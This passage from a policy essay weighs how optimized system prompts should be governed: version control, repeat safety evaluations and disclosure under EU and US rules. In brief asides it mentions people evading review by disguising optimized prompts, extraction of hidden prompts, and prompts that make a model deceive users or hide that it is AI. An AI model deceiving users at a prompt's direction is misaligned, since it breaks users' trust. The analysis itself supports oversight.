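Neumann and colleagues note that the memo doesn't mention system prompts in its section on model evaluations. They infer that its drafters thought reading a prompt was enough. That may go too far, because an agency can request the results of bias tests under the same optional tier. But the memo doesn't require the vendor to run those tests with the prompt in place. A vendor could submit good results for the model alone, along with a harmless-looking prompt, and the agency would still have no evidence of how the model behaves with that prompt.

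The neutrality principle is also hard to apply to optimized prompts, because it forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments in a model's outputs. Suppose a judge model gives slightly higher scores to answers that favor one party, and the optimizer writes a slanted rule as a result. The outputs would be partisan even though no developer intended it. An agency would probably have to rely on users' complaints to discover the problem. It could then ask the vendor to fix the prompt, and end the contract if the vendor refused. The memo also encourages agencies to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new AI features or components. Whether a newly optimized prompt counts as a new feature or component would depend on the contract.

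### Which companies publish their prompts

As of March 2026, according to Chan, xAI had published the system prompts for Grok 4's API, its chat product and its assistant on X. Anthropic had published those for its web and mobile apps but none for its API, presumably because it doesn't add one there. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not published theirs. *Who Controls the Conversation?*, a study of users' views, reports that most developers keep their prompts confidential and that some published theirs after public pressure.

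A published prompt may also differ from the one in use, which Chan says could result from routine updates or unauthorized changes. Chan cites the incident in which Grok 4 produced antisemitic output as an example of an unauthorized change, but doesn't describe how the change got past xAI's controls or suggest that an optimizer made it. Access still matters for optimizers, because a company that lets software put its winning prompt straight into a product has in effect authorized every change in advance.

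### Fine-tuning and prompts side by side

The table combines these rules with what earlier sections found about common practice.

| | Fine-tuning | Handwritten prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make the change | Anyone with the weights, or a customer whose provider offers fine-tuning | Anyone who can edit the product's instructions | The same people, if they have examples and a metric |
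| What they record | New weights, normally under a new name or version | The text, often with a short note that doesn't explain the change | The text and its score; often not the rejected drafts |
| Who approves it | The developer, and the provider if it runs the training | The developer's own team, if anyone | The score picks the winner; a person may or may not review it |
| What they must disclose in the EU | Details of the modification, if it passes the compute test | The prompt, if the company signed the Code and the model has systemic risk | The same as for a handwritten prompt |
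| What US agencies can request | Fine-tuning by a vendor that didn't develop the model | The system prompt | The system prompt |
| How they undo it | Restore the earlier weights | Restore the old text or delete a line | The same, but a prompt with a line deleted needs new tests |

The biggest practical difference is that the model's provider can see less of prompt optimization than of fine-tuning. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own service, the provider runs the training and holds the new weights. The European Commission notes that control of the weights may help decide whether the provider or the customer counts as having modified the model. When a customer optimizes a prompt, the provider receives a few thousand ordinary requests, which may look much like any other testing. CERRE finds that the AI Act doesn't directly require companies to tell the original provider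 when they modify a system.

Neither the Code nor the budget office's memo calls for separate disclosure of whether a person or an automated search wrote the prompt, so readers of the disclosed text may wrongly assume that the company deliberately chose every line.

### Treating optimized prompts as code

Software teams could save every version of an optimized prompt and have a second person approve changes, as they usually do with code. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has adopted part of this approach in a trial of language models that evaluate procurement applications. According to Neumann and colleagues, it applies change controls to "models, prompts and data sets". Their complaint about the lack of version records in the EU's Code also supports this approach. Neither the trial nor the complaint is specifically about optimized prompts.

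Saving each version of a prompt is the easiest of the three possible approaches, since a prompt is a short text file and most teams already have the tools. The other two approaches depend on it, because nobody can test or disclose an unsaved version. Trade secrecy isn't a serious objection, since companies can keep the records private.

The main objection to requiring approval is that it can give false assurance. An experienced programmer can often work out what a changed line of code will do, but the approver of an optimized prompt may be signing off on a thousand words whose effects nobody can predict by reading them. An approval record shows who was responsible, which is useful after something goes wrong, but it is little help in predicting whether something will go wrong. The reply is that a team can base approval on test results as well as the text, though this adds much of the work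 that the second approach requires.

If the rules for optimized prompts are stricter than those for handwritten ones, an engineer can easily evade them by running the search on a laptop, pasting the winning prompt into the product and recording it as an ordinary edit. Reviewers couldn't reliably detect this from the prompt's style, because people already draft many prompts with a model's help. A company can reduce the temptation by applying the same approval process to every prompt and asking for the search records only as supporting evidence.

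### Treating them as training

The second approach is to repeat a set of safety and quality evaluations after every optimizer run, as a careful team would after fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have published the full proposal, but several sources support parts of it. Neumann and colleagues argue that disclosing a prompt should be a starting point for evaluation and can't replace evidence about behavior. A draft guide from Singapore's government proposes testing how system prompts affect data disclosure and the blocking of harmless requests. CERRE's list of changes that may require a new assessment includes fine-tuning and some revised prompts.

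CERRE warns that if too many updates count as substantial modifications, companies may stop improving their systems to avoid the paperwork. But a basic check takes little computing. Running 300 safety conversations with the seed prompt and 300 with the optimized prompt takes 600 runs, less than 9% of the rollouts in GEPA's HotpotQA search. Writing good tests and reading the failures takes far more staff time than running the conversations, although a team can reuse the tests after later searches.

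EU product rules offer another way to save money, since a company that modifies a product doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects the modification leaves unaffected. This works less well for a prompt than for a machine with a new motor and an unchanged door, because a sentence about formatting can change whether the model answers at all. A company would need some evidence that an aspect was unaffected before it skipped the test.

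A company could also evade the requirement by changing one word of the winning prompt and calling the result handwritten. The best solution is probably to test every change to a product's instructions, whether a person or a program wrote it. No one seems to have advocated this rule in print, and running a full evaluation after every corrected typo would be expensive. It would cost less to run a short automatic test after every change and a longer one after each optimization run. Companies could still disguise an optimized prompt to avoid the longer test, but every new prompt would get at least the short one.

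Evaluation can also create false assurance, since it covers only what the testers thought to include. But it is the only one of the three approaches that directly measures what the prompt does. If a company can adopt only one approach beyond basic record-keeping, it should probably choose evaluation.

### Treating them as public documentation

The third approach is to publish the prompts, or at least show them to officials. *AISPA* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly 90% of users wanted more transparency about system prompts and over 70% gave trust as the main reason. The paper proposes a framework for auditing system prompts from the user's point of view, arguing that a well-aligned model can still deceive people if its prompt puts engagement ahead of honesty or tells it to hide that it's AI. The UK's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* asks public-sector projects to document their system prompts,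 while the US order accepts disclosure as one form of evidence.

Neumann and colleagues list three reasons for companies to object to disclosing their prompts: to protect proprietary information, to keep attackers from using a prompt to find weaknesses, and to preserve safety rules. An optimized prompt may also have cost more to produce than a handwritten one, and a competitor could copy it for free.

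One reply is that keeping prompts secret offers little protection. Several papers in Neumann and colleagues' review report high success rates at extracting hidden prompts from many models, although others report effective defenses. Another reply is that companies can disclose a prompt without making it public. Under the EU's Code, they give it only to the AI Office and to evaluation teams. This should satisfy most concerns about competitors, but users still can't check the prompt themselves.

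Optimized prompts raise a privacy problem that seems to be missing from the published debate. A search can copy material from its examples into the prompt, as GEPA did with a person's full name, and publishing the prompt would spread that material further. This is a good reason to remove personal details before publication, but a weak argument for keeping the prompt secret, because those details shouldn't be in a product's instructions anyway if users might be able to extract them.

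The strongest objection is again that disclosure may give false assurance. Neumann and colleagues argue that disclosure rules depend on the assumptions that readers can infer a developer's intentions from a prompt and predict the model's behavior from it. After reviewing 287 papers, they conclude that neither assumption reliably holds, and warn of a "false sense of control". For instance, some papers report that values written in the prompt reduce unsafe outputs, while others find that models follow values learned in training more reliably than those in the prompt. The review collects claims without testing them, so some of the contradictions may come from differences between models and tasks.

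For optimized prompts, the first assumption would fail even if the literature agreed on everything else, because the company's intentions lie mostly outside the finished text. A more informative disclosure would include the full metric and seed prompt and a description of the examples, so that outsiders could compare what the company was trying to achieve with the optimized prompt. No published proposal seems to call for this. Companies might resist it even more than publishing the prompt, since a good metric can take months of work with human raters and would help a competitor with every future search. Evaluators could inspect the metric in confidence, but they would also need to run the model to check whether a high score corresponds to the behavior the company wanted.
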